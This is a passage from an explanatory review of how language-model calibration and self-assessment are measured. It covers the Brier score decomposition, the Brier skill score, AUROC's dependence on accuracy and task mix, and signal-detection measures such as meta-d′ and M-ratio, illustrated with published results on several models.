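Siegert also explains reliability and resolution through a correction that replaces each confidence value with the share of answers that were right at that value. Reliability is the amount by which this correction lowers the Brier score, and resolution is the amount by which the corrected model beats a constant guess. Model B is the baseline after this correction, so the baseline's reliability is 0.305 − 0.240 and its resolution is 0.250 − 0.240. Zhu and Ebert, who work on verifying weather forecasts, write that statistical correction can always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution.

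Both terms are less trustworthy in small samples, because the correction also fits noise in the data. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that the decomposition overstates how much recalibration could improve the score. With 100 answers and an accuracy of 50%, a model with ten confidence values and no discrimination would have an average resolution of about 0.02, twice the baseline's. The problem is worse with token probabilities, because almost every answer has its own value. Researchers then have to group the values into bins, and Siegert explains that the three terms no longer add up exactly to the Brier score because the bin averages differ slightly from the original forecasts.

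### Very low and very high accuracy

Uncertainty is highest at 50% accuracy and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. The table shows how this affects two models with no discrimination. The first model's stated confidence always equals its overall accuracy, and the second's is always 0.9.

| Accuracy | Brier score, stating own accuracy | Brier score, always stating 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.77 |
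| 20% | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 0.05 |

If the first model improves from 5% to 50% accuracy, its Brier score becomes five times worse, even though its estimate of its average accuracy is perfect throughout. To return to a score of 0.0475 at 50% accuracy, it would have to divide its answers into two equal groups, one 95% right and the other 5% right, and state those percentages as its confidence, which would require an AUROC of 0.95. The same Brier score can therefore belong to a weak model with no discrimination or to a moderately accurate model with excellent discrimination.

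The second model's Brier score, by contrast, falls by 0.008 with each extra percentage point of accuracy, even beyond 90%, where its ECE would start to rise. Stated confidence hardly changed with size in Shen's eleven small models, so the Brier score of models like those would improve steadily with accuracy. The score can therefore exaggerate or hide progress, depending on how confidence changes.

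Differences in difficulty can affect the Brier score more than differences in the quality of the estimates. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, simulated predictions for several medical settings. In one setting, perfect predictions had a median score of 0.168. In another, where the true probabilities were closer to 0 or 1, predictions that were all 0.1 too high scored better, at 0.064. Hoessly advises against comparing Brier scores between datasets in which the event occurs at different rates. This advice applies to two language models with different accuracy even when they answer the same questions, because the event being predicted is the model's own success.

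Kadavath and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared models of different sizes. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the Brier score did not fall as models grew. They explained that small models' programs almost never worked, which made a low score easy to achieve. They warned of a similar effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where even their largest model was usually wrong and its low confidence on those failures largely determined the score.

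### Trivia training and unfamiliar tasks

The same paper gives both AUROC and Brier scores for P(IK), the trained estimate of whether a model will know an answer. All the figures are for the 52-billion-parameter model. One version was trained only on trivia questions, and the other on every task in the table except GSM8K.

| Task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, wider training | Brier, trivia only | Brier, wider training |
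|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Mixed arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

When trained only on trivia, the model was far better at telling which problems it could solve in arithmetic than in Python, but its Brier score was better on Python. Poor calibration on arithmetic or a difference in success rates between the two tasks could explain this. The comparison does not include the Brier score the model would get by always stating its average success rate on each task, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

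The Lambada Brier score of 0.431 must reflect very poor calibration. The uncertainty term can never exceed 0.25, so the reliability term must be at least 0.181, which corresponds to a typical gap of 43 percentage points or more between confidence and the true rate. On arithmetic, wider training cut the Brier score from 0.194 to 0.042, while AUROC rose by only 0.059. The uncertainty term cannot explain that drop, because both versions were predicting the success of the same underlying model.

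The GSM8K score of 0.121 may mean little, even though it looks good beside the others. If the model usually succeeded on 15% of the problems, for example, it would score 0.1275 just by stating 0.15 every time.

These Brier scores can also penalize accurate estimates. P(IK) estimates the share of attempts that will succeed, but Kadavath and colleagues counted a question as known, with a verdict of 1, if more than half of the model's sampled answers were right. If the model answers a question correctly in 60% of attempts, a P(IK) of 0.6 is exactly correct but still incurs a penalty of 0.16.

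### Three sizes of Llama 2

ECE and the Brier score can lead to different conclusions about size, as a comparison within one model family shows. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (Rai, Kothari and colleagues, 2025) compares the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2 after further training on two tasks. In the inference task, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the paraphrase task, it decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to the label it chose.

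| Task and size | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, 7B | 0.855 | 0.849 | 0.013 | 0.220 |
| Inference, 13B | 0.883 | 0.832 | 0.055 | 0.190 |
| Inference, 70B | 0.911 | 0.802 | 0.110 | 0.170 |
| Paraphrase, 7B | 0.890 | 0.904 | 0.014 | 0.160 |
| Paraphrase, 13B | 0.891 | 0.907 | 0.017 | 0.160 |
| Paraphrase, 70B | 0.923 | 0.921 | 0.005 | 0.110 |

The smallest model has the best ECE on inference and the largest has the best on paraphrase, while the largest has the best Brier score on both. In every row, ECE is close to the difference between accuracy and mean confidence. The 70-billion-parameter model had a poor ECE on inference because it was right 91% of the time but its average confidence was 80%.

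Rai and colleagues attribute the smaller models' worse Brier scores on inference to their giving lower probabilities to correct labels. On paraphrase, accuracy alone can explain the difference. Their Brier score adds up the squared errors for every label, which doubles the result when there are two labels. Halving it gives 0.080 for both smaller models and 0.055 for the largest. Uncertainty, calculated from accuracy, is 0.098, 0.097 and 0.071 in order of size. The largest model's Brier score is therefore lower by about 0.025 and its uncertainty by about 0.026, which leaves no visible advantage in self-assessment. This calculation does not work for inference because, with three labels, the score also depends on how a model divides its remaining probability.

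ECE and the Brier score also diverged in BERT, an older family of language models. On inference, the smallest version's ECE was 68% lower than the standard version's, but its Brier score was 81% higher.

When Rai and colleagues asked the Llama models to state their confidence as a percentage, the two smaller ones averaged about 99% on both tasks. The largest averaged 90% on inference and 94% on paraphrase, close to its accuracy. If ECE had been calculated from stated confidence, the largest model would probably have had the lowest ECE on inference too.

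### The Brier skill score

The Brier skill score compares a model with the simple alternative of stating its overall accuracy every time:

Brier skill score = 1 − Brier/(a(1 − a)) = (resolution − reliability)/uncertainty

A perfect skill score is 1. A model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence scores 0, and a negative score means that the model's confidence did worse than that constant. The baseline scores −0.22, model A −0.03, model B 0.04 and model C 0.14. Model A had the best plain Brier score of the four, but model C has the best skill score, and model A's confidence did slightly worse than the constant.

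The skill score also separates Finlay and colleagues' two versions of one model, which had similar accuracy and ECE but very different AUROC. The two versions score about 0 and 0.23. Kaddour and colleagues' bug-finding reviews correspond to skill scores of about −0.4 for GPT-5.2-Codex, −2.0 for Gemini 3 Pro and −0.3 for Claude Opus 4.5.

Confidence can carry information even when the score is negative. The baseline's AUROC of 0.60 is better than chance, but its poor calibration lowers the score more than its resolution raises it. Jolliffe and Stephenson note in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that forecasting systems with real skill can look unimpressive on this scale.

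The skill score adjusts for accuracy's direct effect on the uncertainty term, but accuracy can still change the other two terms. Model A improved from −0.22 to −0.03 without any change in how it assigned confidence to right and wrong answers. The score would still depend on accuracy after perfect recalibration. The baseline would score 0.04 and model A 0.026, and the same discrimination at 95% accuracy would give 0.008.

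The skill score is unstable near 0% or 100% accuracy, where its denominator is very small, and undefined at exactly 0% or 100%. Suppose a model states the same confidence for every answer. If that confidence is 5 percentage points below its accuracy, its Brier score is 0.0025 higher than if the two matched. This lowers the skill score by 0.01 at 50% accuracy and by 0.25 at 99%. Chance variation in a single answer's confidence can also have a large effect near the extremes. If a model gets 198 of 200 questions right and states 0.99 for all of them, its skill score is 0. Lowering its confidence in one of the two wrong answers to 0.5 raises the score to 0.37. At 50% accuracy on 200 questions, changing one answer's confidence could not move the score by more than 0.02.

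The skill score also depends on the choice of reference. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 on an easy test and 0.1 on a hard one, and is right 90% and 10% of the time. It has no skill within either test, but if the tests are the same size and a researcher pools them, its skill score is 0.64. The model's confidence does reflect which test is harder, but a reader could easily mistake the pooled score for an ability to spot individual mistakes. Siegert recommends a stronger reference than the overall average where one is available, so that the comparison does not overstate what the forecasts add. For a mixed benchmark, that could be the model's accuracy on each subject.

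### Why researchers still use the plain score

The main argument for the plain Brier score is that it is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the probability it actually believes. If an answer has a probability q of being right and the model states p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The second term is zero only when p equals q. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.21, while stating 0.5 or 0.9 gives 0.25.

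Many plausible alternatives lack this property. Jolliffe and Stephenson discuss a linear score, the absolute difference between confidence and verdict. Under that score, the same answer would have an expected penalty of 0.42 if the model stated its honest confidence of 0.7, but only 0.30 if it stated 1, so exaggerating would lower the penalty. ECE does not single out honest probabilities either, because a model can also reach an ECE of zero by always stating its average accuracy.

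Jolliffe and Stephenson also prove that a proper score of this kind cannot give every constant forecast the same expected result. If the event happens 30% of the time, a strictly proper score must give a constant forecast of 0.3 a better expected result than a constant 0.5, although neither separates one case from another. Rewarding honest probabilities therefore rules out a fixed score for "no discrimination". The skill score has a fixed zero, but when the reference accuracy comes from the same test, it is strictly proper only in the large-sample limit.

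This defence assumes that the model's answers are already fixed. The term q(1 − q) depends on the answer, and it is lower for an answer that is almost certainly wrong than for one with a fair chance of being right. An answer with a 0.4 chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.24 when the model reports that chance honestly, while a deliberately absurd answer given confidence 0 has no penalty. Training on the Brier score alone could therefore favour useless answers. The same term also complicates comparisons between models. Hoessly calculates that overstating a probability by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the expected score, whereas moving the true probability from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.07 even if the forecast still matches the true probability.

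The Brier score is much better for comparing several estimates of the same outcomes, because the uncertainty term is then identical. Kadavath and colleagues compared three ways of asking a model to judge its own answers, and the version with 20 worked examples and several sampled answers for comparison had the best Brier score in every case. They also trained two 12-billion-parameter models to predict which questions one of the two would answer correctly. The model predicting its own success had an AUROC of 0.872 and a Brier score of 0.144, against 0.846 and 0.158 for the other. Both were predicting the same outcomes, so a difference in answer accuracy could not have caused the gap.

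## Whether AUROC is independent of accuracy

Researchers who find that self-assessment has not improved with scale usually rely on AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Barkan and colleagues, for example, calculated it for each model over one pooled set of programming tasks. Unlike ECE and the Brier score, AUROC does not automatically improve when a model gets more answers right. But it is independent of accuracy only under a condition that real models rarely meet, so it can rise or stay flat for several reasons.

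### What leaves AUROC unchanged

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so model B in the first section kept the baseline's AUROC after its confidence values changed. But AUROC does not reward honest probabilities, so it is not a strictly proper score, as *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) notes. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) give the example of someone who is 100% confident in every right answer and 99% confident in every wrong one. This person has a perfect AUROC despite being wildly overconfident whenever they are wrong.

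Temperature scaling preserves the order of a model's confidences across questions when there are two options, but it can change the order when there are more. Suppose a model gives its answer to one question a probability of 0.60 and one rival 0.40. On another question, it gives its answer 0.55 and nine rivals 0.05 each. A temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The first answer's confidence rises to 0.69 and the second's to 0.93, so their order reverses. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, compared 523 image classifiers and found that temperature scaling usually improved AUROC. The networks that improved tended to be those given a temperature below 1.

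AUROC can also stay the same when the share of right answers changes. Written as a sum over the confidence values c that a model uses, it is

AUROC = Σ P(c | right) × [P(below c | wrong) + ½ P(c | wrong)]

The AUROC formula uses the distributions of confidence among right answers and among wrong answers, but not the number of answers in each group. Model A therefore kept the baseline's AUROC as its accuracy rose. AUROC could have changed if the model's right or wrong answers had been divided differently between the two confidence values.

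*On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (2024) argues that researchers can safely compare AUROC between datasets with different proportions of each outcome. That is reasonable when the outcomes don't depend on the predictor. If a hospital starts to see twice as many sick patients, but the distribution of test scores within the sick and healthy groups stays the same, the test's AUROC will not change. In self-assessment, the outcomes are the model's own successes and failures. When a new model solves tasks that its predecessor failed, those tasks move from the failures to the successes, which usually changes the distribution of confidence in both groups. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) concludes that researchers cannot directly compare AUROC for detecting errors between models, because each model makes different errors.

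Galil and colleagues disagree, and consider AUROC suitable for comparing models of different accuracy. They respond to an objection by Ding and colleagues that can be illustrated with five answers. If a model gets only its two least confident answers wrong, every right answer ranks above every wrong one, so AUROC is 1. If the model then learns to get the least confident answer right, without becoming more confident, its accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. But its AUROC falls to 0.75, because the remaining wrong answer ranks above one of the four right ones.

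Galil and colleagues reply that confidence is unlikely to stay the same when the answer changes. This is less convincing for language models, because Xia and colleagues found that a model's confidence often barely changes when it gives a different answer. The second reply, that the less accurate model is better at identifying its errors, is true, but it also means that AUROC can change when a model's answers change and its confidence does not.

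Their best evidence is that AUROC and accuracy were almost uncorrelated across the 523 classifiers (a rank correlation of 0.03), and that the network with the highest AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy. But within families of similar networks, they found strong correlations, some positive and some negative. AUROC rose with size and accuracy in the DLA family and fell with both in the XCiT family. Opposite trends can cancel out in an overall correlation, and studies of scale usually compare models within a family.

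### The mix of easy and hard tasks

Most benchmarks mix tasks of different difficulty, and pooling them can inflate AUROC, as it did the Brier skill score. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 90 right, then answers 100 hard questions with a confidence of 0.3 and gets 10 right. AUROC is 0.5 within each set, because every answer in the set has the same confidence, but it is 0.9 across all 200 questions.

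Pooling the two sets gives 100 right and 100 wrong answers, which form 10,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 8,100 of these pairs, the right answer is to an easy question and the wrong one is to a hard question, so the right answer has higher confidence. In another 100, the right answer is to a hard question and the wrong one is to an easy question, so the right answer has lower confidence. The remaining 1,800 pairs come from within one set and are ties, which count as half. AUROC is therefore (8,100 + 900)/10,000 = 0.90, entirely because the model is more confident on the easy set.

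The table shows what happens as models get better at one set or the other while their confidence stays at 0.9 and 0.3.

| Accuracy, easy set | Accuracy, hard set | AUROC within each set | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Once the model gets 90% right on both sets, its pooled AUROC returns to 0.5, even though it is no worse at identifying errors within either set. Raising its confidence on the hard set to 0.9 would leave AUROC at 0.5, because every answer would then have the same confidence. On this benchmark, AUROC would rise with capability among weak models and fall with capability among strong ones.

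Pooled AUROC is still useful, but it reflects both a model's ability to tell hard kinds of question from easy ones and its ability to spot individual mistakes, and scaling can affect the two differently. If a pooled set of programming tasks is more uniformly easy for stronger models, for example, AUROC could stay flat even though those models detect individual failures better.

Calculating AUROC separately for each subject removes only part of the problem, because questions within a subject still vary in difficulty. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested three reasoning models on 17 tasks, calculated AUROC within each task and averaged the results. When the models stated their confidence once, AUROC averaged 0.574 on law questions and 0.792 on business questions. A single AUROC for all subjects would hide this difference,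 and it would also be higher if the models were more confident in the subjects they did better in.

Psychologists face the same problem when they study how well people judge their own answers. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested the precision of 17 measures using only single-condition experiments, because mixing conditions can strongly affect the results.

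### How better evidence raises AUROC

AUROC can depend on accuracy even when every task is equally difficult. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) give the extreme case of a person who guesses at random between two options. The person's right answers are correct only by chance, so nothing distinguishes them from the wrong ones, and even perfect introspection could not raise AUROC above 0.5. Better evidence helps the person both choose the right answer and judge how far to trust it.

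We can calculate the size of this effect with signal detection theory. Suppose an observer has to decide which of two equally common kinds of stimulus, S1 or S2, is present. On each trial, the observer gets one piece of evidence, x, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of −d′/2 for S1 or +d′/2 for S2, so d′ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations.

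The observer answers S2 when x is above zero and S1 otherwise. Its accuracy, a, is

a = Φ(d′/2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. An ideal observer then uses all the evidence to work out how likely its answer is to be right:

P(correct | x) = 1/(1 + e^(−d′|x|))

This probability rises with the distance of x from zero, so ranking answers by confidence is the same as ranking them by that distance.

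We can find the AUROC by comparing two independent trials with evidence x₁ and x₂. Because the problem is symmetrical, we can assume both stimuli are S2. The first answer is right and the second wrong when x₁ is positive and x₂ is negative, which has probability a(1 − a). In that case, the right answer has the higher confidence if x₁ is further from zero than x₂, which means that x₁ + x₂ is positive.

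The sum of the two values has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so it is positive with probability Φ(d′/√2). This can happen in two ways. Both values may be positive, which has a probability of a², or one may be positive and large enough to outweigh the other. In half of the second group, the positive value belongs to the first trial. The probability that the first answer is right, the second is wrong and their confidence is in the correct order is therefore half of Φ(d′/√2) − a². Dividing by a(1 − a) gives

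AUROC = [Φ(d′/√2) − a²] / [2a(1 − a)]

| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC of an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.58 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

A numerical check avoids the argument about sums. With t as the distance of a right answer's evidence from zero and φ as the standard normal density, AUROC is also

1/[a(1 − a)] × ∫₀^∞ φ(t − d′/2) × [Φ(t + d′/2) − a] dt

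Evaluating this integral with Simpson's rule in steps of 0.5 gives 0.662 for d′ = 1 and 0.800 for d′ = 2. The formula gives 0.661 and 0.800.

The observer uses its evidence optimally in every row, so the rise from 0.66 to 0.80 comes entirely from better evidence. Over most of this range, AUROC rises by about 0.01 for each percentage point of accuracy.

That rate gives a rough check on some earlier results. In Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues' grading study, the larger models were 2 to 4 points more accurate and their average AUROC for stated confidence was about 0.05 higher. An ideal observer's AUROC would rise by about 0.02 to 0.04 with the same gain in accuracy, so better evidence could explain much, but perhaps not all, of the rise. In Shen's Qwen models, AUROC on school science questions rose by only 0.13 while accuracy rose by 58 points. Those questions have four options, so the formula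 does not apply exactly, but better evidence alone could easily produce a rise that small.

The calculation also changes how to interpret a flat AUROC. If a model behaved like this observer but its AUROC stayed at 0.66 while its accuracy rose from 69% to 84%, it would be using a smaller share of its evidence to judge its answers.

#### Evidence from people and language models

Servajean and Servajean tested the effect in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models decided whether a text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 on at least 10,000 items per task. AUROC and d′ had a rank correlation of 0.9. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC differed significantly between tasks in line with d′, but the share of available evidence they used did not.

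In one comparison, AUROC gave the opposite result from efficiency, a measure that divides out d′. DeepSeek had a higher AUROC on the sentiment task than Mistral had on the speech-or-writing task, but Mistral used its evidence more efficiently. This comparison changes both the model and the task. When Servajean and Servajean compared different models on the same task, AUROC and efficiency mostly agreed. They agreed even on the deleted-word task, where GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of either other model, because GPT-5 was also at least as efficient as the others. AUROC is therefore most likely to misrank efficiency when d′ differs a great deal and efficiency does not differ in the same direction.

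Studies of people support the same conclusion. Rahnev found that many of the 17 measures depended strongly on task performance, and cites earlier work with Shekhar that found the same for AUROC.

The formula applies to tasks with two options, normally distributed evidence and no preference for either answer. Fleming and Lau note that AUROC also depends on how strongly an observer favours one of the options. None of the formula's conditions holds when a model predicts whether it can write a working program. The near-zero correlation among image classifiers also shows that higher accuracy doesn't always bring a higher AUROC.

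### Rounded confidence and ties

AUROC stays the same if the confidence values change but keep their order. Rounding can change AUROC because it makes different values equal. For example, if a model is 91% sure of a right answer and 89% sure of a wrong one, the pair is correctly ordered, but if the model states 90% for both, the pair is a tie and counts as half a correctly ordered pair.

The ideal observer with a d′ of 2 has an AUROC of 0.80 if it reports its confidence exactly, and 0.78 if it uses seven levels evenly spaced by the strength of the evidence. If it can only say "high" or "low", its AUROC is 0.73 when it says "high" if at least 88% sure, but only 0.56 when it waits until it is at least 99% sure. The observer has the same information in each case, so with coarse ratings, AUROC depends on a general tendency towards high or low confidence.

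Tied confidence ratings can distort comparisons between model sizes if more accurate models rate most of their answers near the top of the range. A model that states 95% or 100% for nearly every answer produces many ties, even if its internal estimates separate correct answers from incorrect ones well. Large models sometimes use very few values. In Servajean and Servajean's experiment, the models used the whole five-point scale only for the sentiment task, and on the other tasks Mistral used essentially two points.

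Finer scales can have the opposite effect. Del and colleagues also measured confidence as the share of a model's sampled answers that agreed with the most common one. With two samples, this share can only be 0.5 or 1. Average AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.706 with two samples to 0.794 with eight. More samples give a better estimate of how consistent a model is, but they also reduce ties between confidence scores. Rounding the eight-sample results to two values would show how much of the gain came from the finer scale.

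Researchers also need to treat ties, pairs in which a right and a wrong answer have the same confidence, in the same way. The baseline's AUROC of 0.60 counts each tie as half a correctly ordered pair. Gamma, a correlation that psychologists often use, leaves ties out. The baseline has 900 pairs in the correct order and 400 in the wrong order, so its gamma is (900 − 400)/(900 + 400) = 0.38. Galil and colleagues give the conversion gamma = 2 × AUROC − 1, which would give an AUROC of 0.69 here. The conversion is exact only when there are no ties, so it makes models with coarse confidence values look better than they are.

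### What a higher AUROC shows about self-knowledge

Even a genuine rise in AUROC does not show that a model knows more about itself, because it may instead have learned which questions are difficult for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues mention a question, suggested by Owain Evans, that asks for any composite number from 1 to 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about three-quarters of the time, so high confidence on this question requires no knowledge of the particular model.

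"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" compares two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture to test whether a model's confidence reflects its own ability or only how hard the question is. Model A was trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and model B on one copy of it mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. The researchers trained each model to estimate P(IK), its chance of answering a trivia question correctly, and then looked at the test questions that only one model got right.

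| Average P(IK) | 650 questions only A got right | 826 questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Model B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models would give higher values to the same group of questions. Instead, each was about 6 percentage points more confident on the questions only it could answer. P(IK) therefore contains a little information about the particular model.

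In a second experiment, they trained each model on both models' records of success and failure. The AUROC values measure how well each model then predicted success on new questions.

| | Predicting A's success | Predicting B's success |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from model A | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| Starting from model B | 0.863 | 0.872 |

As noted in the discussion of the Brier score, B had an advantage in predicting its own success, but A did not. Measured from the chance level of 0.5, the other model achieved virtually all of A's discrimination and about 93% of B's. An AUROC of 0.86 or 0.87 is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge here, because another model with access to the same record could do nearly as well. However, the two models were very similar, and a less similar model might have predicted their successes less well.

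#### Accuracy and consistency

A model could also predict its success from how firmly it favours one answer. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, tested this with ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They trained each model to predict its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine or arithmetic before answering them, then tested it on topics not seen in training.

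They defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the correct option. They also measured its consistency, which depends only on how concentrated its probabilities are:

consistency = 1 − entropy/log(number of options)

Consistency is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it puts all its probability on one. Suppose a model gives one of four options 95% and divides the rest equally among the other three. Its consistency is 0.82 whether or not the first option is correct, but its accuracy is 0.95 if that option is correct and less than 0.02 if it is not. Questions where the model puts a high probability on a wrong answer therefore show whether its confidence tracks consistency or accuracy.

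Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation on the test questions was 0.73, though part of the increase may come from a change in measurement, because the researchers first asked the models for a number and later read confidence from an added output. The improvement came from different signals on different subjects. For the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, confidence on arithmetic correlated more with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84), while confidence on medical questions correlated more with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model was far too confident on many medical questions where it consistently chose the same wrong option.

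Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how far the test questions were from the training data. The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, while the medical ones covered new specialities. When the researchers gave science or medical questions to models trained on arithmetic, the models' confidence followed consistency instead of accuracy. Across individual questions, too, confidence followed accuracy less closely as the questions became less similar to those in training. Models also learned to match their confidence to consistency earlier in training, and this ability transferred between subjects.

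They call following consistency a first-person form of metacognition because the model uses its own internal state. Following accuracy is closer to a third-person form, because the model learns from its record on familiar topics, much as an outside observer could. Neither lets the model recognise a mistake it holds firmly on an unfamiliar topic.

This matters for studies of scale because consistency becomes a better guide to correctness as a model becomes more competent. Suppose the baseline states 0.9 when it favours one option firmly and 0.6 when it hesitates. A new version has the same confidence on every question, but the number of its 50 firm answers that are right rises from 30 to 45. Accuracy rises from 50% to 65%, and AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.77 even though the new version is no better at looking for errors.

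The same mechanism might explain part of the strongest evidence for improvement with size, Kadavath and colleagues' finding that larger models trained only on trivia were better at predicting their success on unfamiliar tasks. A model that followed consistency could also do so on new tasks, and consistency would become more useful as models grew more accurate. Yax and colleagues did not compare model sizes, and their models answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, so nobody has yet shown that this mechanism contributed to Kadavath and colleagues' result.

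## Measures that correct for accuracy

ECE and the Brier score can improve through accuracy alone, and AUROC can rise because a model has better evidence about its answers. Because of these problems, a third position in the debate holds that neither side can be shown to be right until researchers compare a model's self-assessment with the best that its performance on the task would allow. Servajean and Servajean argue that without this comparison, a difference in discrimination between two models may result only from how well each one does the task.

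Psychologists faced the same problem with people. Their usual solution comes from signal detection theory, which separately measures how well an observer can distinguish two things and how readily the observer gives one answer or the other.

### Two quantities behind every answer

Suppose a model has to classify 200 film reviews as positive or negative, and half of them are positive. As in the previous section's ideal-observer calculation, each review gives the model a single evidence value, drawn from one of two overlapping normal curves whose centres are d′ standard deviations apart. Positive reviews tend to give higher values, and the model answers "positive" whenever the value exceeds a boundary called the decision criterion, c. A model's criterion can lie anywhere, unlike the ideal observer's, which was halfway between the two centres.

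Nobody can observe the evidence directly, but two rates reveal both quantities. The hit rate is the share of positive reviews that the model calls positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative reviews that it calls positive. If z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1, then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

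c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

If the model answers "positive" for 84 of the 100 positive reviews and 16 of the 100 negative ones, its accuracy is 84%, its d′ is 2 and its criterion is 0. If it then becomes more inclined to answer "positive", and does so for 93 of the positive reviews and 31 of the negative ones, its accuracy falls to 81% and its criterion falls to about −0.5, but its d′ is still about 2.

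Servajean and Servajean showed that instructions can shift a language model's criterion. They warned GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 that one of two possible answers carried a high risk, and in most cases the models then gave that answer less readily. When GPT-5 had to decide whether sentences came from speech or writing, its criterion was −0.13 without a warning and −1.21 or 1.00 with one, depending on which answer the warning was about. The models' d′ usually stayed about the same, but it changed significantly in 4 of 27 comparisons, once by 41%. Using d′ and the criterion to separate ability from readiness is therefore useful but imperfect.

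### Confidence as a second judgement

A model's answer is its first judgement, and its confidence is a second judgement about that answer. In signal detection theory, both can draw on the same evidence, and confidence should rise with the distance of that evidence from the criterion, the boundary between the two possible answers. If the model can report only "high" or "low" confidence, two further boundaries separate these ratings, one on each side of the criterion. A five-point scale needs four on each side.

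This limits how informative the confidence can be. If the model with a d′ of 2 and an accuracy of 84% uses all its evidence and reports high confidence for 55% of its right answers, it should report high confidence for only about 11% of its wrong ones. If it does so for 31% instead, its confidence carries less information than its evidence.

An ideal observer with a d′ of 1 would produce exactly this pattern, 55% and 31%. That value is the model's meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau introduced the measure in 2012. Because meta-d′ and d′ have the same unit, we can divide one by the other:

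M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

The model's M-ratio is 1/2, or 0.5. A second model with an accuracy of 69%, and therefore a d′ of 1, could rate its confidence "high" at the same rates, for 55% of right answers and 31% of wrong ones. Both models would have an AUROC of 0.62, but the second would have an M-ratio of 1 because its ratings separate right answers from wrong ones as well as its evidence allows. M-ratios above 1 are also possible, for example if an observer gathers more evidence between answering and rating its confidence.

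To estimate meta-d′ from confidence ratings, researchers first calculate d′ and c from the answers alone. They then count how often right and wrong answers received each rating, separately for the two possible answers. Finally, they search for the meta-d′ and confidence boundaries that make those counts most probable, while keeping the ratio of the fitted criterion to meta-d′ equal to c/d′.

### Three commercial models on two-choice tasks

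Servajean and Servajean applied this method to the three tasks from the previous section: judging sentiment, telling speech from writing, and spotting a deleted "the". They used 20,000 pieces of text for the sentiment task and 10,000 sentences for each of the others. The models gave each answer and its confidence rating in the same reply.

| Task and model | d′ | Meta-d′ | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
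| Sentiment, GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment, DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Sentiment, Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing, GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Speech or writing, DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Speech or writing, Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Deleted word, GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Deleted word, DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
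| Deleted word, Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

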